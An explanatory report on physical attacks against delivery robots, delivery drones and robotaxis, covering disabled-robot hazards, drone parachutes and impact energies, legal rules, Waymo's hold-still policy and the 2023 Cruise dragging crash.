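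Some observational studies of delivery robots may be too short to measure attacks. For Mineta Transportation Institute's *Robots Among Us* (2022), students watched delivery robots in San José for 12 hours in total and counted close calls. If the robots made two deliveries an hour, the students would have seen 24 deliveries. Even if people attacked one delivery in 50, as in Berkeley, the students would have had about a 62% chance (0.98^24) of seeing no attacks.

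### What happens after a robot is disabled

A robot that someone has toppled on a pavement may leave too little room for a wheelchair user to pass, though most pedestrians can step around it. If the robot is lying across a kerb ramp, the slope that joins the pavement to the road, the wheelchair user may have to turn back or travel among the cars. A blind pedestrian could trip over the robot.

Serve warns its investors that robots blocking pavements or kerb ramps could lead to claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act. It adds that incidents involving robots and disabled people have already led some places to ban or restrict deliveries. Serve does not link those incidents to vandalism. Working robots can also block the way, but they can move aside when somebody needs to pass, which a robot immobilised by an attack cannot do.

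A robot pushed into the road is probably most dangerous to cyclists, who can fall if they hit it or swerve. Kiwibots stood only about knee-high, and one lying on its side would be even harder to see at night. A cyclist travelling at 15 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop. A car's occupants are better protected if they hit a small robot, but the driver may swerve into somebody else. In some of the Philadelphia incidents, robots were run over, apparently without anyone being hurt.

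Delivery robots sometimes get stuck on crossings without being attacked. Such TV's *Move, slowpoke! Estonian delivery robot gets a KICK from pedestrian at crosswalk* describes one in Tallinn that stopped halfway across a road with two lanes of slow traffic. Most drivers waited patiently, and a man gave it a slight kick, possibly to get it moving again. Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* describes police officers stopping traffic for a robot that had been stuck in snow at a crossing. In both cases people had time to react, because the traffic was slow or the police had stopped it.

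At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crossing against a red light, and a bus driver braked sharply. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The bus hit the robot.

Nobody had attacked the Starship delivery robot that entered a pedestrian crossing. Starship said the robot had misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the traffic lights, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The company kept its robots away from the junction while it investigated. It announced changes to its software, according to AI Incident Database's *Passengers*.

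The passengers were injured when a heavy bus slowed suddenly and they fell. The robot's weight and speed had little to do with it. A light, slow robot is less likely to hurt someone by running into them, but it can still make a driver brake or swerve. The outcome also depends on luck. Nobody was hurt when a robot hit the wheel of a turning bus in Tallinn in April 2020.

An attack might cause a different kind of accident from the 2026 collision, in which the robot moved into the road unexpectedly. A disabled robot lies still, which gives most drivers longer to notice it, but it may stay in the road for many minutes, and every approaching driver or cyclist has to notice it in time.

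When an attacker breaks a robot open, the owner usually pays for a repair and the customer loses a meal. The attack may also leave sharp fragments on the pavement or damage the battery. A Kiwibot once caught fire on the Berkeley campus, though there is no sign that an attack caused the fire.

### Whether an operator may sacrifice an empty robot

Serve treats most abuse of its robots as a repair cost. Kashani told Semafor that such behaviour was natural while people learned to share public spaces with robots. He said the robots can survive being kicked over, and cleaners remove graffiti at night unless it looks good. The company does not call the police or try to identify the attacker unless a situation is dangerous.

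There is a good ethical argument for letting the robot take the damage. An owner can replace a machine worth $2,500 or $10,000, but a robot that pushed through a crowd to escape might injure someone. One woman in Philadelphia has said that a delivery robot ran over her foot and scratched her leg while she waited at a junction, even though nobody was attacking it. Stopping also does little harm in a false alarm, since a robot that stops for a curious child is only slightly delayed.

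Operators also have a commercial reason for tolerance. According to Semafor, their success depends partly on people liking the robots, and pursuing a drunk student over one kick would probably not help. Not every operator is so tolerant, and Starship made a report to the police in Sheffield. But even a company that prosecutes vandals can let its robots stop for them.

Critics can object that an attack on a cheap robot may still endanger other people. The owner pays for the repair, but a robot left in the wrong place could injure a wheelchair user, cyclist or bus passenger. Suppose, for illustration, that the average attack costs the owner $100 in repairs, and that one attack in 1,000 leads to an injury that costs somebody else $100,000. Other people would then lose an average of $100 per attack, as much as the owner, and an operator that counted only its repair bills would overlook half the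 total cost.

Delivery robots may spend little of each trip in the road. Suppose a half-hour delivery includes five crossings of 12 metres each, at Avride's top speed of 5 mph. The robot would be in the road for about 27 seconds, or 1.5% of the trip. If people attacked robots as often as they did in Berkeley, and were equally likely to do so at any point in the trip, they would attack a robot while it was crossing a road in about one delivery in 3,400, and few of those attacks would disable it.

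That risk is small for each delivery but adds up across the industry. Starship had made more than 9 million deliveries by December 2025, according to Estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership* (2025). At the same rate, about 2,700 of them would have involved an attack while the robot was on a crossing. The true number is probably much lower, because few places are likely to be as hostile as Berkeley was. But the estimate leaves out robots that people push off the pavement into the road.

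Serve also argues that its robots make streets safer overall, because they carry much less kinetic energy than the cars they replace. This may well be true, and it is a good reason to allow delivery robots, but it does not excuse an operator for leaving a broken robot on a crossing.

An operator can accept the loss of a robot without leaving it in the road. If the robot can still drive, it could creep the last few metres to the kerb once nobody is in its way, remaining fail-operational just long enough to clear the road.

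Something like this may have happened after the bus collision in Tallinn. Starship said its data showed the robot had ended up in a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. But the city's transport company alleged that the robot had left the scene, which can be an offence. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, also reported that the robot had left before the police arrived. An operator that moves a robot out of danger should therefore tell the police at once where the robot has gone.

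If the robot cannot drive, a person has to move it. One adult can probably lift a 20 kg Kiwibot, but not a 250 kg robot. Brakes that lock when the power fails may also make a heavy robot hard to push. Passers-by often help, as they did in Tallinn and Pittsburgh, and Yu and colleagues suggest that robots could communicate their limitations more clearly when they need help. But an operator cannot count on a stranger's help at midnight, which is when someone kicked over the robot in Philadelphia.

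The case for sacrificing an empty robot is therefore strong, as long as the operator removes it quickly. Serve already sends staff to damaged robots and makes an exception to its tolerant policy when there is danger. That exception should cover a robot lying in a traffic lane or across a kerb ramp, even after the attacker has left. Operators could demonstrate prompt removal by publishing how long their disabled robots stay in place.

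## Attacks on delivery drones in flight

A drone in flight has to stay fail-operational until it lands. Unlike a ground vehicle standing still, a hovering drone needs its rotors to hold up its whole weight, which continuously drains the battery.

A drone with fixed wings might be able to glide if it lost thrust at cruising speed. Amazon, Zipline and Alphabet's subsidiary Wing all fly drones that take off vertically on rotors and cruise on fixed wings. Wings are less help to a hovering drone, which has no forward speed and must lose height to gain some. The Irish company Manna flies drones without wings.

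Delivery drone fleets are growing quickly. Amazon planned to reach nearly 500 American cities and towns by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026), and Wing expects to operate from more than 270 Walmart stores by 2027.

### From spare motors to a parachute

A damaged drone has up to five fallbacks. The table lists them from the least drastic to the most.

| Fallback | Damage that rules it out |
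|---|---|
| Continue on the spare motors | Loss of too many motors, or vibration that spreads to the others |
| Return to base | Too little thrust or battery for the distance, or loss of navigation |
| Land at a chosen spot nearby | Loss of steering or position data |
| Land at once | Loss of lift or balance |
| Open a parachute | Damage to the parachute or its trigger, or too little height |

Zipline states on its website that its drone has five propellers and can fly with three. Manna's drones have eight motors and need at least four, according to The Irish Times' *Trailblazer Manna faces challenges in battle for drone delivery dominance* (2026), whose writer has a small indirect investment in the company. Amazon says that no single failure can make its MK30 drone lose control. But DroneXL's *Four delivery drones, one table* points out that neither Amazon nor Wing gives the number of motors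 a drone can lose in its filings with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). That number matters most in an attack, which can damage several parts at once.

According to Zipline's *What is happening when a pod or drone lands by parachute?*, a Zipline drone that detects a fault abandons the delivery and flies to the nearest dock. Wing's drones can also return to base. If they can't, they make a slow "contingency landing". Wing programs them to aim for trees, fields and other places with few people, according to its *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*. Staff then collect the drone.

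Zipline and Manna also fit parachutes. When Zipline's opens, the propellers stop and the drone sounds an alarm, according to the company's written answers in DroneXL's *Zipline*. Manna's staff can bring a drone down themselves. An Irish regulator told councillors that the company has a separate link that can "kill it immediately out of the sky", according to Dublin Inquirer's *Amid plans for food-delivery drones to spread across Dublin, some worry*.

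Wing and Amazon mention no parachute in their filings. Wing relies instead on a light airframe made mostly of foam. Amazon's MK30 weighs up to 83 pounds (38 kg), so it depends more than the other drones on never having to use its last fallback.

An accident in Balbriggan, north of Dublin, in July 2022 illustrates how quickly a drone can run through its fallbacks. Nobody had attacked the Manna drone, but an attack could also break a propeller. AAIU's *Unmanned Aircraft, GEN 3.8, Tankardstown, Balbriggan, Co. Dublin* (2024), a report by Ireland's Air Accident Investigation Unit, reconstructs the flight:

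1. The drone had climbed to 71 metres when a bolt broke and a propeller blade came off one corner.
2. The software raised the thrust on that corner, and the drone held its height for about 20 seconds.
3. Vibration upset the main flight computer's calculations, so a backup computer took over. About five seconds later, the vibration destroyed the other motor on the same corner.
4. The drone began an automatic return to base, but the turning this required made it sink.
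5. Its descent reached 8.5 metres per second. The remaining motors stopped and the parachute came out.
6. By about 20 metres above the ground, the drone had slowed to 4.9 metres per second. It landed upside down on grass near a public footpath.

Manna mounted two motors on each corner so that one could take over if the other failed, but they shared an arm, and vibration from one wrecked the other, a common cause failure. The attempt to return also used up height that the parachute needed. At 8.5 metres per second, a drone covers its last 20 metres in less than two and a half seconds, so the software has to detect early that a fallback is no longer possible.

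The parachute did not slow the parts that had already come off. The blade cut the head of a man who was mowing his lawn, though he did not need stitches, and a fragment hit another man on the shoulder without injuring him. The parachute still seems to have helped, since the recorded speeds show that it nearly halved the rate of descent. Silicon Republic's *Manna investigating drone crash in Co Dublin during routine flight* reports that people online dismissed it as useless because it had opened so low.

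### How hard a falling drone hits

A drone of mass m that falls from a height h without air resistance hits the ground at a speed of √(2gh) with a kinetic energy of mgh, where g is 9.81 m/s². For a 5 kg drone falling from 45 metres, that is about 30 metres per second and 2,200 joules. If a parachute slows the drone to 5 metres per second, its kinetic energy at impact, ½mv², is about 63 joules.

Under the FAA's rules for small drones that fly over people, an impact must not injure a person more severely than a rigid object transferring 11 or 25 foot-pounds of energy (about 15 or 34 joules), depending on the drone's category. The European Union's limit for one class of light drone is 80 joules transferred to the head.

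After a free fall, the drone's impact energy is about 65 times the higher American figure. With a parachute, it is nearly twice that figure but below the European one. These comparisons somewhat overstate the danger, because a foam or plastic drone crumples and passes on only part of its energy. Air resistance also slows a real fall, especially for a light drone with large wings.

Most delivery drones are much heavier than 5 kg. The one in Balbriggan weighed up to 23.6 kg and landed under its parachute with about 280 joules of energy, eight times the higher American threshold. Without a parachute or air resistance, it would have hit the ground with about 16,000 joules after falling 71 metres, so a parachute can remove some 98% of the energy and still leave enough to hurt someone badly. Zipline's drone weighs just under 63 pounds (29 kg) with a full load, according to the FAA's *Reevaluation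 of the Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026). At an assumed 5 metres per second, it would land with about 360 joules.

F3322, a standard from the American body ASTM International, covers the design, manufacture and testing of parachutes for small drones. The parachutes are meant to reduce the energy of an impact when a drone can no longer fly stably, and complying with the standard helps an operator apply for permission to fly over people. Under American rules, a small drone must weigh less than 55 pounds, so Amazon's and Zipline's loaded drones are too heavy to qualify.

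A drone under a parachute also drifts. If it opens the parachute at 100 metres and sinks at 5 metres per second, a wind of 6 metres per second carries it 120 metres sideways during the 20-second descent. This happened on a smaller scale near a hospital in Inverness, Scotland, in 2019, when the parachute of a 6 kg survey drone opened unexpectedly at about 100 metres. Murray reports in the Strathspey Herald that the motors stopped and the drone drifted away on a light wind.

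Zipline's drones made two parachute landings in Texas in the summer of 2026, and DroneXL records no injuries from either. In July, one came down on a residential street in Greenville, about three feet from a parked pickup truck. In September, another landed in the southbound lanes of Highway 6 in Cypress. Neither was reported as an attack, and Zipline has not explained what went wrong. A slow descent protects people from the impact, but a driver could still swerve to avoid the drone and crash.

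### Shootings and their outcomes

The best-documented attack on a delivery drone took place in Lake County, Florida, on 26 June 2024. Dennis Winn, a 72-year-old retired fire captain, was cleaning his pool when he heard a drone about 75 feet up. The company DroneUp was using it to demonstrate deliveries for Walmart. Winn thought it was spying on him and shot it with a handgun.

After a Florida man shot at a Walmart delivery drone, it flew back to the store and landed under its own power, according to heise online's *Florida man arrested for shooting at Walmart drone*, although several headlines said he had shot it down. The crew had heard the shot and driven away. Deputies found a bullet hole in the cargo, Fortune (2024) reported, which may explain why the drone could still fly. A hit to the battery or a flight computer might have brought it down.

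The damage to the drone was an estimated $2,500, according to Flying's *Florida Man Arrested on Charges of Shooting Walmart Delivery Drone*. Winn's charges included shooting at an aircraft, a felony in Florida. A court ordered him to pay $5,000 in restitution, according to DroneDJ's *Retiree shoots down drone, faces legal fallout and $5,000 fine* (2024).

Landowners had been shooting at private drones for years, and some of those did fall:

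- **California, 2014:** A man near Modesto shot down a neighbour's home-built drone. A small-claims court ordered him to pay $850.
- **Kentucky, 2015:** William Merideth shot down a drone that he said had flown over his garden while his daughters were outside. A local judge dismissed the criminal charges. The drone's owner, David Boggs, then asked a federal court to rule that the flight had been lawful, but in *Boggs v. Merideth* (2017) the court dismissed the case because it lacked jurisdiction.
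- **Virginia, 2016:** Jennifer Youngman shot down a drone that two men were flying near the home of the actor Robert Duvall, according to Roberts (2016), in *Ka-Blam! Woman Shoots Drone Near Godfather Actor’s Home*.

Two recent Florida cases involved police drones. In one, in March 2025, Justin Kress shot at a drone that deputies were using to watch him on his rural property before an arrest. He pleaded guilty to attempted destruction of an aircraft, and in September 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison and ordered him to pay $8,200 in restitution. WFTV's *Ocala man receives 15-month prison sentence for shooting at police drone* (2026) does not mention whether the drone fell, landed or returned.

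In June 2026, deputies in Lee County arrested a man who had allegedly fired a BB gun at a sheriff's drone. The drone was helping to search for a bear, according to *Caught on camera* (Viviani, 2026). *Florida man uses BB gun to shoot at police drone* (The Independent, 2026) reports that the sheriff's footage shows both the alleged shooting and the arrest. The drone may therefore have stayed in the air, though another camera could have filmed the arrest.

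Attacks on delivery drones seem to be far rarer than attacks on pavement robots. Wing has made more than a million deliveries. If people had attacked its drones as often as they vandalised Kiwibots in Berkeley, there would have been more than 20,000 attacks. Few people can reach a drone, and it is usually gone within a minute or two. However, nobody publishes a count of attacks, and an operator may not know why a drone failed.

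Crashes without any reported attack are better documented. *Amazon delivery drone slams into Michigan roof* (Jackson, 2026) reports that an Amazon drone crashed onto a roof in Michigan in November 2026, just after making a delivery, and that the FAA began looking into it. DroneXL's *Drone Delivery Tracker* lists two incidents for Zipline, none so far for Wing, and either seven or nine for Amazon, because its totals disagree. The incidents include collisions, uncontrolled descents and parachute landings, so these are not counts of attacks.

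### Shooting at a drone under US law

Federal law treats drones as aircraft. Under 18 U.S.C. § 32, anyone who wilfully damages, destroys or disables an aircraft within the statute's scope, or attempts to, can face up to 20 years in prison. Kress's case shows that prosecutors will use this offence for a drone without having to prove that the drone was lost. States can add their own charges, as Florida did against Winn.

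Landowners often argue that the drone was trespassing. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court sided with a chicken farmer whose land lay under the path of low-flying military planes. It held that landowners control as much of the air above their land as they can occupy or use. The Court did not set a precise height, and how the principle applies to drones remains unsettled. *Boggs v. Merideth* might have clarified this, but the court in that case did not address the question.

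Even a landowner with a good trespass claim may not have the right to shoot at a drone. The usual remedies are to complain to the police or sue the operator. A stray bullet or a damaged drone may also hit a neighbour who has no part in the dispute.

Anyone injured by a drone that falls after an attack may have a claim against its owner as well as the attacker. Delaware and South Carolina make aircraft owners absolutely liable for injury from falling objects, according to DroneXL, and Wisconsin presumes that the operator is liable. It is unclear how these laws would apply to a drone that someone else shot down. If owners had to pay even then, they would have a stronger reason to fit parachutes.

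### The rules after a failure

Most American commercial drones fly under the FAA's Part 107 rules. Flights beyond the operator's sight need an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The large delivery companies also hold air carrier certificates under Part 135, which covers small airlines and charter operators.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would create a standard route to approval for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. As of 3 December, the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, where it had been since July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Part 108 therefore did not yet impose any duties on operators after a failure.

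The proposed BVLOS rule would keep drones at or below 400 feet and require them to take off from controlled-access sites, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. Controlled access would protect a drone while it loads and charges, but not while it hovers over a customer's garden. The rule would also rely on manufacturers to declare that their drones meet technical standards the FAA has accepted.

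US rules do not require every delivery drone to carry a parachute, since the FAA has approved 36 Amazon sites for a drone without one. According to DroneXL, towns cannot require one either. Part 107 requires a report within ten days of a crash that causes serious injury, loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. A drone shot down over an empty field may therefore never appear in the accident reports.

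European rules sort drone flights by risk into open, specific and certified categories. Manna flies in the specific category, so it assesses the risks, agrees protective measures with the Irish Aviation Authority and needs new permission for significant changes. It also holds a certificate that lets it approve some of its own flights. The drone in Balbriggan had no certificate of airworthiness and did not need one.

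What a European operator must do after a failure therefore depends largely on the measures it has agreed. In Balbriggan, the drone's termination system stopped the motors and opened the parachute, and staff carried out an emergency plan. Manna suspended flights until it had found the cause, and later redesigned the propeller hub so that a broken bolt would not release a blade. The company contacted the aviation authority on the day of the accident, but the accident investigators, who are separate from the authority, first learned of it from social media.

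Neither system gives operators a specific procedure for an attack. An Irish councillor asked what would happen if "one smart alec with a slingshot" targeted a drone. The regulator described the measures for any loss of control: a parachute, a siren and routes over places where people are likely to be indoors. Those measures would also help in an attack, but the regulator did not estimate how often people might attack drones.

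### Hovering high or low

Manufacturers disagree about how close a drone should come to the customer. Amazon's descends to 13 feet and drops the package. Wing's stays at 23 feet and lowers it on a line, and Manna's does the same from about 50 feet. Zipline's hovers at about 330 feet while a pod with its own propellers travels down a line. Zipline's team thought coming near the ground was noisier and less safe, according to Scientific American.

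The table below gives each drone's hovering time and the energy of a fall from its hovering height at full weight, assuming no air resistance or parachute. Manna's figures combine the weight of the model in the 2022 accident with the hovering time in Manna's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Drone | Hovering height | Time there | Energy of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon MK30 | 4 m | 4 s | 1,500 J |
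| Wing, smaller model | 7 m | 30 s | 440 J |
| Wing, larger model | 7 m | 30 s | 760 J |
| Manna | 15 m | 40 s | 3,500 J |
| Zipline P2 | 100 m | 75 s | 28,000 J |

Zipline's drone stays too high for a person to hit with nearly anything they can throw. Even without air resistance, a stone would have to be thrown at about 44 metres per second to reach it, which is close to the speed of the fastest baseball pitches. The height gives much less protection against guns. Zipline's drone also spends the longest time over the customer, although its noise is fainter and people may be less likely to notice it.

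People on the ground can still reach the line. If a customer pulls or tangles it, Zipline's drone and pod detach, leaving the customer with the pod and its line. The company gives up a cheaper part to keep the aircraft flying, much as an operator might sacrifice an empty delivery robot. The pod has its own parachute in case something goes wrong while it is high up.

A drone can still do harm when it falls from a low hover. Even Wing's smaller drone would fall with about 13 times the energy of the higher American threshold, though its foam would absorb some of that energy. A low drone also has almost no time to recover. Amazon's would hit the ground in under a second, too soon for a parachute to help much even if it had one.

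Manna's experience suggests that a parachute may still help at lower heights. In June 2023, one of its drones hit a building in Balbriggan while descending to make a delivery, and its parachute opened. The drone landed in a clear area and hurt nobody, but was substantially damaged, according to AAIU's *Final Report* (2026). The landing may have been harder than the one in 2022, when the damage was minor, or the building may have caused most of the damage.

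The longer fall from a high hover is a limited drawback, because hovering low shortens the possible fall for only part of the trip. Every drone also has to cruise between stops, Amazon's at 180 to 377 feet and Wing's at 150 to 300 feet. The height of the hover still matters because the customer may be standing nearby, but an attacker can also shoot at a drone on its way there.

Hovering high is probably the better defence for a drone with a reliable parachute. It keeps the drone out of most people's reach and leaves time for the parachute to open and the alarm to warn anyone below. A heavy drone without a parachute is just as hard to reach at that height, but if an attacker disables it, the longer fall makes the impact worse.

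## The case for holding still when a person is near

Waymo keeps a car still while anyone stands close to it, even if that person is attacking it. The doors stay locked, support staff stay on the line, and the riders wait for the attacker to leave or the police to arrive.

### What Waymo tells riders and the police

Waymo has explained this policy in short statements to riders and reporters. For example, it assured Doug Fulop's group that they would be all right behind locked doors, and in 2024 it told Pena that staying inside is "often the safest thing to do". After someone tried to blind the sensors on Robert Moreno's car, Waymo emailed him that it had "a team nearby to assist if need be".

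In May 2024, Waymo's help page for riders carried the company's advice to call 911 if they felt threatened. A button in the app makes the call and alerts support staff, who may speak to the riders through the car. Waymo warned that the car "may remain stationary until police arrive" and that people outside might be addressed through a speaker. It also asks riders whose trip stops unexpectedly to keep their seat belts on and leave the steering wheel and pedals alone.

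A passenger who gets out can make things worse for anyone still inside, because a Waymo car will not drive itself while a door is open, according to the company's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), a manual for police and fire crews.

Riders and support staff can change the destination or tell the car to pull over, but the staff cannot choose its route, according to The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024). A police officer at the scene can drive the car manually. In March 2026, a Waymo stood unresponsive near a shooting in Austin, Texas. An officer contacted the company, climbed into the front seat and drove the car into a nearby parking garage. The episode took less than three minutes by Waymo's count, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

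Waymo will let someone move a stuck car in an emergency if that person is at the scene and can check around the car first. By June 2026, Waymo had trained more than 35,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders.

The policy does not seem to have changed since Sherman Watson's account of his ten-minute ordeal became public in July 2026. Barmann complained at the time that Waymo had done little about the danger to riders, and news outlets do not appear to have reported a new policy since.

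### Why a rule without exceptions may be safer

Waymo has not published a full argument for its rule, but there is a strong one. A two-tonne car can crush a person at walking pace, and few attackers carry anything as deadly. None of the 11 known attacks since 2024 on Waymo cars carrying riders led to a reported serious injury inside the car. In several of them, driving off could have killed someone holding on to the car or standing on it.

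The person at the bumper may also be harmless. In late August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father, and a Waymo stopped within 13 feet of her. The father thought it had nearly run her over, but Waymo says it would not have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). Software should be able to tell a fallen toddler from a man beating on a window, but both could be there at once, with the child hidden by a crowd around the car. A crowd can also push someone who is trying to get away against the bumper. Others near the car may be drunk, confused or trying to help, like the man who, in July 2024, told an attacker to let a Waymo go.

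Suppose that Waymo made an exception and let a car push past an attacker. Someone would have to decide that an attack was under way:

- If riders could decide, an impatient one could report an attack to get through a protest.
- If support staff could decide, a frightened caller could talk them into moving the car when they had only a partial view of the street.
- If the software decided, a prankster might provoke it into driving at somebody else.

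If the rule to hold still near a person has no exceptions, nobody can be persuaded or tricked into making one. Phil Koopman, a vehicle-safety researcher, told The Washington Post that riders cannot command a car to break the rules of the road, for example by driving at a person in self-defence.

Such a rule is also easier to test. An engineer can check whether a car ever starts moving while a person is within a given distance. To check that it does so only when an attack justifies the risk, the engineer would have to judge each case, including how to weigh a rider's injury against an attacker's. The safety standard UL 4600 offers no method for that.

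The rule is predictable, so people can obstruct a car for fun, knowing it will always yield. A group of laughing cyclists delayed a Waymo carrying a Washington Post reporter through Golden Gate Park by weaving in front of it. A company could reasonably accept many such delays to avoid one death.

Finally, a stationary car does not escalate a confrontation. The attacker in July 2024 dared the car to react, and a sudden lurch would have given him the fight he wanted. The rider who faced a man with a knife that autumn wished someone had "slammed on the gas", but the man walked away within moments and hurt nobody.

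This last step is the weakest, because holding still avoids a new provocation but does not calm someone who is already violent. Fulop's attacker raged at a motionless car for six minutes, and the man in July 2024 went on to beat a bystander almost to death.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

The best evidence for Waymo's caution is a crash in which a robotaxi from its rival Cruise moved when it should have stayed still. At about 9:30 p.m., the empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in downtown San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled.

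Cruise (2024) released two investigations into what followed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car. Exponent timed the events from the moment the robotaxi struck the woman:

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The woman lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands it to brake and steer |
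| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | It registers a mismatch between its wheel speeds and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because her body was resisting one of the wheels. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

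The car set off again because of two errors. The first was that its collision system classified the impact as a side collision instead of a frontal one. Just before the impact, the car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors that the system relied on, leaving only her raised leg in view, bent towards the next lane. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but Cruise had programmed the car to respond to a side collision by moving to the outermost lane and stopping there.

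The robotaxi then made a second error. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so it drove on. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not identify them as part of a person or keep track of them.

In its report for Cruise, Exponent found no broken hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The car worked as Cruise had built it but misjudged the situation, which is the kind of failure that ISO 21448 covers. According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on before finding out what had happened.

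Remote staff might have prevented the dragging if the car had waited for them. They connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear that the car had hit someone, but it had paused for only a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over. Koopman concludes that a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. He thinks a short wait for remote staff is justified after a collision, even if the car blocks traffic.

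Neither investigation was fully independent. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors (Smith, 2024). Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and its published report has many redactions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. Their account of the dragging is still damning, and Cruise had no reason to make it look worse than it was.

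The crash also shows what a company can lose when its car moves with a person in the way. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise paid the woman a settlement of roughly $10 million, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024, according to *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). Waymo therefore has a commercial reason to be cautious as well as a safety one.

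### What the crash implies for attacks

The Cruise crash is weak evidence against driving away from someone whom the car can see clearly and who is not in its path. Nobody was attacking the Cruise car, and it was trying to pull over rather than escape. An attacker standing a metre away in full view is also much easier to locate than a woman under a wheel.

But many attacks make it hard for a car to track people nearby. Attackers lean on the bodywork, climb on the roof and cover the sensors, and any of them may slip and fall beside a wheel. The Cruise car first detected the woman 38 seconds before it hit her, yet it lost track of her when she was closest. A car with a man on its bonnet could likewise lose track of him once it moved and he fell.

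Such a mistake would be dangerous even at low speed. The Cruise car never exceeded 7.7 mph, about the pace of a steady run, while it dragged the woman. If trapped cars were allowed to creep forward, their low speed would reduce the force of a first contact, but a person who went under a wheel could still die.

Waymo's 2025 guide for first responders says that a car that detects a collision will brake to a full stop and notify staff at once, but Waymo's *What to do after a collision* warns riders that, depending on the severity, the car may continue driving to reach a safe place to stop. The two documents are compatible if the car always stops first. But if the software judges the severity by itself and then drives on, Waymo is relying on the kind of judgement that failed at Cruise. The case for a rule without exceptions would be stronger if Waymo also applied that rule after every collision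 with a person or with anything the car could not identify.

### Whether locks and glass can hold until help comes

Holding still protects riders only if the locks and windows keep attackers out until the attack ends or help arrives. Riders have estimated how long three of the known attacks lasted. Koopman lists when help arrived at the Cruise crash, which gives a rough comparison for the wait.

| Event | Approximate length |
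|---|---|
| Attack on Anders Sorman-Nilsson | 5 minutes |
| Attack on Fulop | 6 minutes |
| Attack on Watson | 10 minutes |
| Cruise crash: from alert to 911 dispatchers until emergency crews were on the scene | 6 minutes |
| Cruise crash: from impact until the company's field staff arrived | 10 to 15 minutes |

If a rider called 911 one minute into an attack and the police took six minutes, they would arrive seven minutes after it began. By then, the people attacking Sorman-Nilsson and Fulop would have left or moved away. In Fulop's case, the police arrived shortly after the attack ended. Watson would have endured seven minutes of attack instead of ten.

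Six minutes may be optimistic, because that was the response time for a woman trapped under a car in the centre of a large city. Dispatchers may give a lower priority to a man hitting a car, since police treated even the attack on Watson as a property offence. Nobody appears to publish police response times for attacks on robotaxis, so it is unclear how typical these figures are.

A stationary car at least gives the police a fixed location to go to. In November 2024, several young men in another car followed a Waymo that was taking a woman named Stephanie and her sister home. When Stephanie called 911, the dispatcher said they could not send a police car to a moving vehicle, The Washington Post reported. The men gave up when the Waymo was a minute from her house.

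Waymo's promise of a team nearby is harder to rely on. If its field staff take as long as Cruise's did, they would arrive as the longest of these attacks ended, or later. Support staff on the phone can reassure riders and contact the police, but the man with the knife came and went before his target could call anyone. The external speaker might help by telling an attacker that the police are on their way, but neither The Star's account of Fulop's attack nor Barmann's account of Watson's mentions anyone using it.

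Nobody has yet reported an attacker getting into a locked robotaxi and reaching a rider, but the glass is less reliable than the locks. In August 2025, according to the San Francisco District Attorney, a man caved in the windscreen of an occupied Waymo by stamping on it about six times. That would have taken much less time than any police response. A windscreen is laminated and may still keep someone out after it breaks, but Watson's attackers smashed several windows.

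### Whether attackers mean to kill

Most known attackers seem to have wanted attention, money, a phone number or the satisfaction of damaging a robot, and they eventually left. Waiting is much less effective against someone who means to kill the people inside, which Fulop's attacker said he wanted to do.

No rider was seriously injured in 11 attacks, which is encouraging but does not prove much. If each attack had a 24% chance of seriously injuring a rider, 11 attacks would still have about a 5% chance of causing no such injuries (0.76^11). The real risk is probably far below 24%, because the most frightening attacks are the most likely to be reported, but 11 cases are too few to show that it is below, say, 2%.

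The beating in July 2024 is evidence for both sides. It shows that someone who blocks a robotaxi may be capable of nearly killing a stranger. But the victim was standing in the street, while the rider inside the car had no reported injuries. The locked doors may have protected the rider.

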